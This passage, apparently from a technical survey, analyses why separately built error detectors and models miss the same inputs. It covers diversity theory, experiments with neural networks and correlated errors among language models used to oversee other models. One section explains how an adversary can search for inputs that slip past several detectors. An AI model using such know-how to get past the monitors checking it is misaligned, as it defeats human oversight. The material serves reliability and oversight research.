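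The formula gives an average over all the pairs of detectors engineers might have built. A particular pair can do much better by luck, and two detectors from the same population may have no misses in common. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to getting two heads in two tosses, which doesn't show that a coin is biased. Engineers can look for such a pair by building many detectors, but they need enough labelled errors to tell a pair that really overlaps little from one that only looked good in the test.

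Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applies the same argument to hardware components whose probability of failure depends on their operating environment. If two shutdown valves are both more likely to stick in frost, they will stick at the same time more often than the product of their separate failure rates would predict, even if they wear out independently.

### The limit of majority voting

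Adding a detector always improves a filter chain, but it can make a majority vote worse. At a difficulty of 0.6, most detectors miss a snow error, so adding more voters makes it more certain that the majority will be wrong. On ordinary errors, adding voters quickly makes the vote almost perfect.

| Detectors voting | Miss rate | Miss rate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 1.4% |
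| 5 | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 0.07% |
| 21 | 8.3% | almost 0 |
| 101 | 9.8% | almost 0 |

A vote of three detectors does slightly better than one detector because it misses almost no ordinary errors. With seven or more, the vote does worse than a single detector, and with very many its miss rate approaches 10 percent, the share of errors that occur on snow. An engineer who assumed the detectors failed independently would expect the vote to become nearly perfect as more were added.

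Eckhardt and Lee show that, in general, as the number of voters grows, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs with a difficulty above one half, plus half the share with a difficulty of exactly one half. They also show that if no input has a difficulty above one half, a majority vote is at least as good on average as a single version. A large enough vote will therefore almost always catch an error with a difficulty of 0.45 and almost always miss one with a difficulty of 0.55.

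Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, prove the same limit for a majority vote over a language model's repeated answers to one question. They compare the vote with a "sequential" alternative, which here means one agent reasoning for longer, not detectors in a filter chain. With enough samples, voting beats longer reasoning if the vote's limiting error rate is lower than the error rate that remains however long the single agent reasons.

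Anchan and Sen also find that the correlation between pairs of detectors gives only an upper bound on this limit. In the runway example, a miss rate of 6.9 percent and a correlation of 0.49 imply a limit of at most 14.4 percent, and the true limit is 10 percent. If the detectors instead all gave the same verdict on a random 49 percent of errors and were independent on the rest, the miss rate and correlation would be the same, but the limit would be only 3.4 percent. To learn whether more voters will help, engineers have to count the errors that most detectors miss.

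### Two methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same population. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that engineers build by different methods. Method A has a difficulty function θ_A and method B has θ_B. On a given error x, both detectors miss with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over the errors gives

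joint miss rate = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two different methods can miss the same error less often than they would if they failed independently.

Suppose half of the main model's errors come from fog and half from glare. A detector built by method A misses 10 percent of the fog errors and 50 percent of the glare errors, and a detector built by method B has the reverse rates. Each detector misses 30 percent overall, so their joint miss rate would be 9 percent if they failed independently.

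| Pair | Both miss, fog | Both miss, glare | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| B and B | 25% | 1% | 13% |
| A and B | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Two detectors of the same kind both miss an input more often than they would if they failed independently, while a pair with one of each kind does so less often. All the detectors have the same individual miss rate, so measuring those rates would give no reason to prefer the mixed pair.

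However, one group of errors that is hard for both methods can cancel the benefit of their opposite weaknesses. Suppose fog and glare each account for 40 percent of the errors and snow for the other 20 percent, and each method misses 80 percent of the snow errors. Each detector now misses 40 percent of all errors, so a pair that failed independently would jointly miss 16 percent. The mixed pair jointly misses 16.8 percent, of which 12.8 points come from snow. This is still better than two detectors of the same kind, which jointly miss 23.2 percent.

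That last comparison holds in general. The joint miss rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average for the two same-method pairs, because the product of two numbers is never larger than the average of their squares. Mixing methods is therefore a sensible default when neither is known to be better. But two detectors built with the better method can miss less than a mixed pair. If A misses 10 percent of every kind of error and B misses 50 percent, two A detectors jointly miss 1 percent and a mixed pair misses 5 percent.

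Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, think the covariance will probably not be negative in practice. A good reason to agree is that a blurred or badly lit image contains less information for any detector. Littlewood and Miller also showed that the best way to distribute methods depends on the rule that combines the results. They derived an optimal allocation for certain systems that work if any one version works, as a chain of error filters does. For two-out-of-three systems, they found no simple result that engineers could apply without assumptions they cannot check.

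All this requires methods that fail on different inputs, and methods that look different may still fail on the same ones. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes diversity in the development process, in the finished products and in how the products fail. Engineers can arrange the process and inspect the products, but only differences in failure reduce the joint failure rate. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes a related choice between random diversity, where teams work separately, and enforced diversity, where a designer makes them use different algorithms or data structures. Retraining a detector with a new random seed is a weak form of random diversity. The mixed pair above needs enforced diversity, and the designer has to guess correctly which differences will make the detectors fail on different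 inputs.

### Two ways in which training data create dependence

Training data can cause detectors to miss the same inputs in two ways. Detectors trained on the same sample all lack examples of whatever that sample left out by chance. Training each detector on a separate sample from the same population solves this problem, but every sample will still contain few examples of whatever is rare in that population.

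To separate the two effects, let m(x, D) be the probability that a detector trained on sample D misses error x. This is a probability because training involves random choices even when the sample is fixed. The difficulty θ(x) is the average of m(x, D) over all the samples the engineers might have collected.

The law of total covariance splits the covariance of two quantities into the covariance that remains when some shared circumstances are held fixed, averaged over those circumstances, and the covariance of their averages as the circumstances change. The shared circumstances here are the error x and the sample D. When both are fixed, only separate random choices in training remain, so the detectors fail independently. What is left is the variance of m(x, D), which has one part for differences between errors and another for differences between samples:

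joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ across errors + average over errors of the variance of m(x, D) across samples

If the engineers collect a separate sample for each detector, the last term disappears, but the variance of θ remains because both samples come from the same population.

In the runway example, snow errors had a difficulty of 0.6. Suppose this is because half of all possible training samples include enough snow images. A detector trained on one of these samples misses 20 percent of snow errors, and a detector trained on any other sample misses all of them, so the average is 60 percent. Ordinary errors have a difficulty of 0.01 whatever the sample.

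| Two detectors | Jointly missed, per 1,000 errors |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 4.8 |
| Separate samples | 4.8 + 31.3 = 36.1 |
| One shared sample | 4.8 + 31.3 + 16.0 = 52.1 |

When the detectors share a sample, either both lack snow images or neither does. Separate samples remove those 16 joint misses, but snow is still rare in both samples, and the remaining rate of joint misses is more than seven times what it would be if the detectors failed independently.

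Splitting an existing data set in two, unlike collecting a second one, halves the number of images each detector learns from, and this hurts detection of rare cases most. If only a quarter of the half-size samples contain enough snow images, the difficulty of snow errors rises to 0.8 and the joint miss rate to 6.4 percent. In that case, the engineers would do better to train both detectors on all the data.

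Adding snow images to both detectors' training data reduces the variance directly. If that lowers the difficulty of snow errors from 0.6 to 0.2, the joint miss rate of the two detectors falls from 3.6 to 0.4 percent. Adding a third detector without more data lowers the rate only to 2.2 percent. However, engineers must know that snow is the problem before they can add the right images.

Testing can change the difficulty function too. Popov and Littlewood study programs whose developers fix the faults that tests reveal. Each program becomes more reliable, but some kinds of testing also make the programs more alike. They note that testing could in principle even out the difficulty and make failures independent, but could also make the difficulty more uneven, and they do not know how realistic the favourable case is. The equivalent for trained detectors is tuning them all on the same validation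 set until each performs well. The remaining errors are then likely to be of kinds that the validation set does not contain.

### Shared labels, features and inputs

Detectors have labels in common as well as training images. The labels tell them which outputs of the main model are wrong. If the people who label the images regularly mistake a taxiway for a runway, they will mark an output that makes the same mistake as correct, and every detector will learn to accept it. The difficulty of that error is close to 1, so adding detectors does almost nothing, and a fresh sample labelled under the same instructions has the same fault. Labels play the same role as the specification for ordinary programs. Littlewood and colleagues point out that teams who never talk can still communicate indirectly through a common specification, for example when one team finds a mistake in it and the managers send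 a correction to all of them.

Wrong labels can also hide the joint misses they cause, because a test that uses them counts the accepted output as correct. Knight and Leveson acknowledged the same limitation in their experiment. It would not have detected a fault common to all 27 programs and the reference program, though they considered such a fault very unlikely.

Many detectors also start from a pretrained network, which has learned general features from a large collection of images. If that network turns a runway and a straight road into nearly the same internal values, a detector that receives only those values can hardly tell them apart. Training two such detectors on separate images does not help, because the pretrained network loses the information before either detector receives it. In the formula above, the pretrained network acts like a shared sample and adds another variance term.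 Giving one detector a different pretrained network removes that term only to the extent that the two networks learned from different data and lose different information.

This problem is worse for detectors that read the main model's internal values or confidence, because they depend on the network whose errors they are meant to catch. If fog leads the runway network to represent a road as a runway, its internal values may look normal and its confidence may be high. A detector that reads the values and one that reads the confidence can then both accept the result. The voter that Pitale and colleagues propose is vulnerable to this problem.

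Even a detector that uses none of the main model's values receives a biased selection of cases, because it has to catch the main model's errors, and the main model makes more of them on hard images. Suppose snow appears in only 1 percent of images, and the runway network is wrong on half of those and on 4.5 percent of the rest. Snowy images then account for about 10 percent of its errors, as in the running example. Suppose engineers test a detector by misplacing boxes on randomly chosen images, and these boxes are as hard to detect as real errors on similar images. The detector will miss 1.6 percent of the misplaced boxes but 6.9 percent of the network's real errors. Two such detectors will both miss about 0.4 percent of errors in the test and 3.6 percent in use.

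Anchan and Sen model this dependence simply, by multiplying the share of errors a verifier would catch by the probability that it does not share the cause of the failure with the system it checks. A verifier that would otherwise catch 90 percent of errors, but shares the cause in 30 percent of cases, catches 63 percent. They assumed this relationship and did not measure it, but it is a more cautious starting point than expecting the verifier to catch all errors at the rate it catches unrelated ones.

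### When someone chooses the inputs

All the averages above depend on how often each kind of input occurs. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and Littlewood and colleagues stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. An adversary who wants an error to get through chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random, so the averages no longer describe the risk.

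If the adversary knows only how the engineers built the detectors, the best choice is the kind of error with the highest difficulty, which in the runway example is snow. Two detectors jointly miss 3.6 percent of naturally occurring errors but 36 percent of snow errors, and a majority vote among very many detectors misses nearly all snow errors. Using two methods with opposite weaknesses offers some protection. The fog-and-glare pair misses 5 percent of either kind, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing between them. But the adversary can still gain by choosing a third kind of error that is hard for both methods, if one exists.

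An adversary who can test the actual detectors has a greater advantage, which remains even if the detectors fail completely independently. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 percent of errors, their misses are independent, and every error is equally hard to detect. Both detectors then miss 1 error in 10,000, or about 100 of a million possible errors, and the adversary needs to find only one of these. An adversary who tries errors at random has a 63 percent chance of finding one within 10,000 attempts, and an adversary who learns from each rejection may need far fewer.

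Once someone finds an input that gets past both detectors, they can use it again. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, and the same is true of a detector that gives a fixed verdict for each input. The probability of 1 in 10,000 described the engineers' uncertainty about an error drawn at random, but both detectors miss the chosen error every time. Adding a third independent detector with a 1 percent miss rate would reduce the number of errors that get through, out of a million possible errors, from about 100 to about one. The search would take longer but could still succeed.

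Small random changes to an input can make a known miss less likely to recur. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly altered inputs that had made Knight and Leveson's programs fail, then ran the programs on the altered inputs. Depending on the fault, the altered input caused another failure between 0 and 99 percent of the time. An adversary would look for the faults near 99 percent, so this defence works only if the detectors have few large regions of input that they all miss.

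## Experiments with separately trained networks

The difficulty function explains why separately built detectors miss the same inputs, but it doesn't give the size of the effect. To measure it, researchers train several neural networks, control what they share, and count the inputs on which they fail together. Most of these networks do a main task, such as reading a handwritten digit, rather than check another model. Such a network fails when its answer is wrong, and a group's joint failure rate is the share of inputs that every network in the group gets wrong.

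### Separate data and small changes in structure

In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on two standard image datasets. EMNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten letters, which the network has to identify. The team used 60,000 of these images for training, 20,000 for validation and about 65,000 for testing. CIFAR10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and machines in ten classes.

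The two networks in a pair could differ in three ways. They trained either on the same images or on two sets with no images in common. Either both had two convolutional layers (which respond to small patterns anywhere in an image), or one had a third. Their random starting weights came from either the same kind of distribution or two different kinds. Gottschalk and colleagues trained each of the eight combinations ten times.

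Changing the structure or the starting weights had almost no effect on the correlation between the two networks' errors. On the letters, the correlation was 0.71 in every combination with shared data and 0.57 or 0.58 in every combination with separate data. On the photographs, separate data lowered it from about 0.74 to about 0.65. Statistical tests rejected independence in every case.

Training on separate data also made each network less accurate, which cancelled the benefit. The table compares pairs that were alike in all three respects with pairs that differed in all three. The last two columns are calculated from the formula for the joint miss rate of two correlated detectors.

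| | Each network wrong | Correlation | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, all shared | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters, all different | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs, all shared | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22.3% | 7.7% |
| Photographs, all different | 33.7% | 0.65 | 25.9% | 11.4% |

The more diverse pair failed together as often as the other pair on the letters, and more often on the photographs. Anyone looking only at the correlation would have thought that the more diverse pair was better on both.

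The drop in accuracy is a little odd, because Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network trained on half of the data to keep the comparison fair, and equal amounts of data should give equal accuracy. The networks with separate data probably received fewer images each. If so, the experiment shows the effect of splitting one data set, and collecting a second one might give better results. If the letter networks had kept their accuracy while the correlation fell to 0.58, the joint failure rate would have dropped from 6.5 to about 5.4 percent, which is still seven times the rate under independence.

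An earlier experiment with split data had a similar result. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), Hans Dermot Doran and Monika Reif split the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained the same kind of network on each half and added the networks' outputs. The pair classified 99.57 percent of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.58 percent for one network trained on all the images. The pair was also slightly less accurate with two other versions of the network. Doran and Reif find this promising, but the results are weak support for adding a second network.

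Gottschalk and colleagues also roughly tested whether difficulty explains the shared failures. If it does, failures should be close to independent among images of equal difficulty. They sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. Among the letters in the most uncertain group, the correlation fell to about 0.45 with shared data and to between 0.25 and 0.28 with separate data. Uncertainty is only a crude measure of difficulty, so the remaining correlation is weak evidence against this explanation.

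The results are more worrying for the half of the letters about which the networks were most certain. The correlation there was at least 0.96, so if one network was confidently wrong, the other almost always was too. Mislabelled letters would produce this pattern, but Gottschalk and colleagues do not examine the images. Whatever the cause, a confidence threshold would accept these errors and a second network would confirm them.

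### Larger differences in structure

Adding a third convolutional layer is a small change, and Doran and Reif tested larger differences. Two of their five networks were fully connected (each unit receives every output of the previous layer), and the other three were convolutional. Within each type, the networks differed only in how many bits they used for weights and signals. Doran and Reif ran the networks in pairs and compared their answers.

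On 10,000 test digits, the two networks in a pair disagreed on 0.30 to 1.58 percent of images and agreed on a wrong answer for 0.17 to 1.12 percent, depending on the pair. Comparing their answers is a simple way to detect errors, so one network can be treated as the main model and the other as its check. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Main model | Check | Main model's errors | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
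|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A | Fully connected B | 160 | 48 | 112 | 25 |
| Fully connected A | Convolutional A | 160 | 141 | 19 | 17 |
| Convolutional A | Convolutional B | 42 | 21 | 21 | 25 |
| Convolutional A | Fully connected B | 42 | 25 | 17 | 127 |

The two fully connected networks gave the same wrong answer on 112 digits. If they had failed independently, both would have been wrong on only two or three. The second network catches only 30 percent of the first network's errors when used as a check on it, while a convolutional network catches 88 percent.

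Part of that improvement comes from Convolutional A's accuracy, since it makes only 42 errors and so cannot confirm more than 42 of the main model's. The lower half of the table gives a better idea of the effect of using a different structure. Fully connected B makes 151 errors and Convolutional B only 49, yet Fully connected B confirms slightly fewer of Convolutional A's errors, 17 compared with 21. That difference of four images could easily be chance, and Fully connected B raises five times as many false alarms as Convolutional B.

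The most accurate network got 16 digits wrong that the least accurate one got right. The errors were therefore not nested, although Doran and Reif had also thought that the less accurate network of a pair might be right only where the more accurate one was.

In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) trained 14 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They included both convolutional networks and transformers, and formed all 364 possible committees of three. When the committees decided by majority vote, most were less accurate than their best member. Averaging the members' scores worked better, but many committees still did not beat their best member.

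They also took 11 networks with different structures from one larger network, so all 11 shared a set of weights. The 165 committees made from these networks improved on their best members by less than 0.04 percent. Varying the structure evidently helps little when the networks share weights, so detectors built on one pretrained network may also gain little from being combined.

### Training networks to fail differently

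Gottschalk and colleagues next trained two networks together and penalised them for making the same mistake. When one network is wrong about an image, the training objective includes a penalty of −log(1 − q), where q is the probability the other network gives to the same wrong answer. The penalty is 2.3 when q is 0.9 and 0.1 when q is 0.1. A weight, λ, sets how much the penalty counts compared with ordinary accuracy.

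With λ at 200, the correlation on the letters fell below 0.3, but the average accuracy fell from over 91 percent to about 72 percent. A mild penalty, with λ at 7.5, worked best. The correlation was then about 0.5, and the pair's joint accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5 percent. Gottschalk and colleagues define joint accuracy both as the share of images that at least one network gets right and as the accuracy after adding the networks' probabilities. The 93.5 percent figure fits the first definition, since it leaves the same 6.5 percent of joint failures as the table above. If so, the penalty removed about a seventh of the joint failures.

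With five networks, whether the penalty helped depended on how they were combined. At λ = 10, at least one network was right on 97 percent of letters, compared with 96 percent for networks trained separately, but a majority was right on 90 percent, compared with 92 percent. At λ = 100, one network kept an accuracy of 91 percent while another fell to 39 percent, so the training had lowered the correlation by making some networks much less accurate.

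Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising the correlation directly. This made the correlation negative, but the committee improved less than with the other penalty. A low correlation is therefore a poor goal for training, because training can achieve it by making good networks worse.

Rosales and colleagues found much the same with larger networks and damaged images. They trained committees of three ResNet50 convolutional networks and tested them on photographs overlaid with water drops, lines, plasma patterns or checkerboards. Penalties that pushed the members towards different predictions did not make the committees more accurate on these images. An objective that balanced the committee's accuracy against its members' accuracy gave better results on three of the four kinds of damage.

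Three networks with different architectures, trained without a penalty, gave more varied wrong answers than three ResNet50s trained with a penalty to make them disagree. On an index that is 0 when all members agree and rises as their answers spread out, the mixed committee scored 0.77 on wrongly classified images with lines, and the penalised one scored 0.69. However, networks can give different wrong answers and still fail on the same image, as when three networks call a taxi a boat, a shed and a tractor. Rosales and colleagues report accuracy and diversity scores but no joint failure rates, so their results don't show how much the mixture reduced shared failure.

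### Giving each network a different input

In the experiments above, all the networks in a pair or committee received the same image. To imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues used 3D-MNIST, which represents digits as clouds of points in space. They rotated the digits by five angles and flattened each rotated digit into an image. They trained five networks, each on one angle, and at test time each network received the same digit from its own angle.

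The average correlation between the networks' errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks trained separately on the same letter images. The next table gives the share of test images on which enough networks were right.

| Networks that are right | Letters, measured | Letters, if independent | 3D digits, measured | 3D digits, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 96% | 99.999% | 97% | 99.9% |
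| At least 2 | 94% | 99.97% | 92% | 98.4% |
| At least 3 | 92% | 99.4% | 82% | 89.6% |
| At least 4 | 90% | 93.3% | 65% | 63.3% |
| All 5 | 85% | 62.4% | 39% | 23.7% |

The independent figures apply the binomial formula to networks that are 91 percent accurate on the letters and 75 percent accurate on the digits. (For the letters, Gottschalk and colleagues print lower predictions, such as 72 percent for at least four, which their own formula does not give at the accuracy they state.)

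A single letter network is wrong 9 percent of the time, and all five are wrong together 4 percent of the time, so the other four remove little more than half of the failures. A single digit network is wrong 25 percent of the time and all five only 3 percent, an eightfold reduction and by far the largest in these experiments. That is still about 30 times the rate expected if the networks failed independently. The two committees are hard to compare because they worked on different data and the digit networks had much more room to improve. The penalty for shared mistakes gave no further benefit once the inputs differed.

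A majority vote gains less. On the letters, a majority of the five networks is right 92 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for one network alone. On the digits, the majority is right 82 percent of the time and one network 75 percent.

Doran and Reif saw a hint of the same effect when they rotated flat images of digits. One of their networks misread 11 images of the digit 8, but it read each of them correctly at some angle, and ten of them at about 340 degrees. To use this in a detector, engineers would also need to know how often rotation turns a correct reading into a wrong one, which Doran and Reif illustrate with only one typical digit.

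The experiment that came closest to independence used survey records instead of images. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) presents a way to grade three or more classifiers without knowing the right answers, using how often they agree and disagree. The method assumes that the classifiers err independently, so Corrada-Emmanuel tried to build classifiers that do.

Four identical small networks predicted whether a person in a United States census survey had a job. Each trained on different people and received three facts about each person that the others did not. For example, one network used marital status, citizenship and hearing difficulty. There are 200,200 ways to divide the available facts like this, and Corrada-Emmanuel tried about 100 to find one that worked well.

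The reported error correlation of about 0.02 is a covariance. Two networks that were each right 60 percent of the time and made identical errors would have a covariance of 0.24, so on the usual scale, where identical errors score 1, the correlation is below 0.1. The published counts for one test of 20,000 people allow a more direct check. Three of the networks were all wrong about the same 279 people. If their errors were independent within each group, multiplying their error rates separately for people with and without jobs would give an expected total of 281.

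Achieving this independence reduced accuracy. In that test, 90 percent of people had jobs, so always answering "employed" would have produced 2,000 errors, whereas a majority vote of the three networks produced 3,003. Corrada-Emmanuel wanted to demonstrate independence rather than build the best possible classifier, so the low accuracy does not mean the experiment failed. It does suggest that three facts were too few to do the task well.

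The experiment changed both the training records and the input facts, so it is unclear which change produced the independence. It was probably mostly the facts, because in the letter experiment, using separate images alone left the correlation near 0.6. To get the same independence for a runway, engineers would need sources that share little information but are each good enough to judge the runway on their own. A camera and a laser scanner might work, although fog can affect both.

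### Several objects in one image

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) combine networks that each draw boxes around the cars, people and other objects in images of street scenes. They argue that older measures, which mark a whole image as right or wrong, are too coarse for this task, and propose two replacements.

Each image has a list of its real objects and every false box drawn by at least one network. A network handles a real object correctly by finding it, and a false box by not drawing it. Cov_OD is the share of the list that at least one network handles correctly, and Cer_OD is the share that all of them handle correctly. Both are averaged over all images. In Nagao and Machida's example, two networks receive a picture of a person, a bike and a dog.

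| | Network 1 | Network 2 | At least one right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Found | Found | Yes | Yes |
| Bike | Found | Missed | Yes | No |
| Dog | Missed | Missed | No | No |

Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. The older measures are both 0, because neither network got the whole picture right.

Nagao and Machida interpret Cov_OD as the highest accuracy that any voting rule could reach, and Cer_OD as the lowest. To reach the upper limit, a rule would have to choose the right network for each object. Cov_OD can also rise when a network makes a mistake. If Network 2 draws an extra box around nothing, the list grows to four items. Network 1 handles the new item correctly by drawing no box there, so Cov_OD rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

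The experiments tested the measures on 2,000 scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. In one arrangement, a single network received images from up to five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. In the other, up to five different networks received the image from the centre camera.

| | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | All wrong (1 − Cov_OD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one camera | 0.806 | 0.806 | 19.4% |
| One network, five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 | 9.7% |
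| Two networks, one camera | 0.904 | 0.725 | 9.6% |
| Five networks, one camera | 0.956 | 0.628 | 4.4% |

A second network reduced shared failure as much as four extra cameras did. Cameras 30 centimetres apart take nearly the same picture, while the three-dimensional digits were turned by at least 20 degrees, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict. The outer cameras were also at a disadvantage because Nagao and Machida scored them on the objects visible from the centre.

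Adding a network or a camera can never lower Cov_OD, so some of the rise is automatic. The accuracy of the combined output is a harder test. Nagao and Machida measured it with mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes. With five cameras, the score fell from 0.522 to 0.387 under the best of three voting rules. Combining four different networks raised it to 0.609, but the best single network scored 0.588. The combined output achieved very little of the improvement that seemed possible from Cov_OD.

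Nagao and Machida then compared all 21 pairs of seven networks. Three of the networks belong to the YOLO family, and pairs within that family had a Cov_OD of about 0.85. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, reached 0.929. Nagao and Machida conclude that networks with different architectures make more complementary errors.

That is only partly convincing. SSD and YOLOv5n have different architectures but the lowest score, 0.842, while every pair that includes FCOS scores above 0.91. FCOS may find objects that the others miss, or it may draw more false boxes, which would also raise Cov_OD. Nagao and Machida also do not describe the images used to train the networks, so differences in training data may explain some of the gaps between pairs.

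A third network added at most 0.017 to the best pair's score. Nagao and Machida recommend choosing one that has a low Cer_OD with both existing networks. RT-DETR fits this description and gave the highest three-network score, but YOLOv5n, whose values were almost as low, came fourth of the five candidates. A low Cer_OD can mean that a network is right about different things, or just that it is often wrong.

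### From networks to error detectors

These percentages do not transfer directly to error detectors. The correlations above come from all the test images, but a detector's misses concern only the main model's errors, which tend to be the harder cases. Convolutional B is wrong on 0.49 percent of all digits but confirms half of Convolutional A's errors. Two detectors might have a lower correlation on the main model's errors than two networks have on all images, because the errors include few easy images. Even so, the share of errors that both detectors miss might be far larger than the share of all images that both networks get wrong.

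Two classifiers can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement then reveals the error. Detectors that only accept or reject lack this advantage because they can miss an error only by accepting it, so the variety of wrong answers that Rosales and colleagues measured does not help a pair of such detectors.

Most of the joint failure rates come from tiny images and small networks. Larger, more detailed images may offer detectors more independent clues, but engineers are also more likely to start from a shared pretrained network when working with them. Experiments on letters and digits do not establish which effect would be stronger.

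The reasons for shared failure also apply to detectors, because a blurred image or a wrong label affects a network whether it names an object or judges another network's answer. Separately trained detectors are therefore likely to share misses, and a new random seed or an extra layer shouldn't count as diversity. Giving detectors different inputs is the most promising remedy, provided each input contains enough information to detect errors. A lower correlation does not by itself show that detectors share fewer misses.

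## Observations of existing language models and of detectors in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained the networks and decided what each pair would share. Other evidence comes from finished products, mainly large language models (networks that generate text, such as those behind chatbots). Nobody controlled how these models differ, and many of their makers do not disclose how they trained them, so researchers can count how often two models err together but can seldom say why. The counts still matter because engineers now use these models to check other models' answers.

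### Measures that allow for accuracy

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so a measure of shared error has to remove that agreement. Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10, and they choose the same wrong option on 5 of those 10.

| Measure | What it counts | In this example | If errors were unrelated |
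|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | Both right or both wrong | 80% | 68% |
| CAPA | Same option chosen | 75% | 65.3% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | Same wrong option, out of the questions both get wrong | 50% | 33.3% |
| Jaccard overlap | Both wrong, out of the questions at least one gets wrong | 33.3% | 11.1% |

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose CAPA, which stands for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

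CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The example gives (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives every option, so two models that are almost evenly split between two options count as similar even if their top choices differ. Error consistency uses the same formula with its own two percentages, which gives 0.375 in this example.

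With detectors that only accept or reject, errors could get through on all 10 questions that both models get wrong. A detector that compares the two models' answers lets errors through only on the 5 questions where both give the same wrong answer.

The chance figures in the table do not account for some questions being harder than others. As in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, these differences can raise the scores even of models built separately. A high score therefore shows that two models are poorly suited to checking each other, but not that they have anything in common beyond the questions they were given.

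### What the large comparisons found

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guesses among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often two models are wrong on the same question.

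Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because two unrelated models may well choose the same wrong option if it results from a common slip. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline by estimating, for each question, how often other models choose the same wrong answer. This better tests whether two particular models are unusually alike, but it also removes any mistake that nearly all models share, and such a mistake would harm a detector just as much.

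Kim and colleagues then looked for model characteristics associated with shared errors. Among models of similar accuracy, two from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often on HELM and 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. For two models from different companies, the fitted equation gives 60 percent agreement if both have average accuracy and 74 percent if both are one standard deviation above average.

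Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that buying models from different vendors cannot establish independence, because the vendors may train on much the same public data. Ghanem reports no measurements but suggests measuring independence by dividing a detector's miss rate on the main model's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the earlier runway example, the detector missed 6.9 percent of real errors and 1.6 percent of randomly misplaced boxes, a ratio of 4.3.

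Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models tended to have higher CAPA scores, which matches the link with accuracy that Kim and colleagues found. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute, because the best models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

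### Signs from newer models

Evidence from newer models is mixed, and the measures differ. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, on commonsense questions with a misleading but prominent cue. The five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker models, while Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. This seems to contradict the trend, but the ranking uses Jaccard overlap, which is low for any pair with very different failure rates. If one model fails on 5 questions and another on 50, their overlap cannot exceed 0.1, even if the second model fails on all 5 questions that the first one failed.

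*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares models that classify documents. RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than generate it, shared fewer errors with the text-generating models than they shared with each other. Its error overlap with them was still 0.24 on one task and 0.27 on another, while unrelated errors would have given about 0.13 on one of the tasks. Using a different kind of model seems to reduce shared errors, but not enough to justify multiplying error rates.

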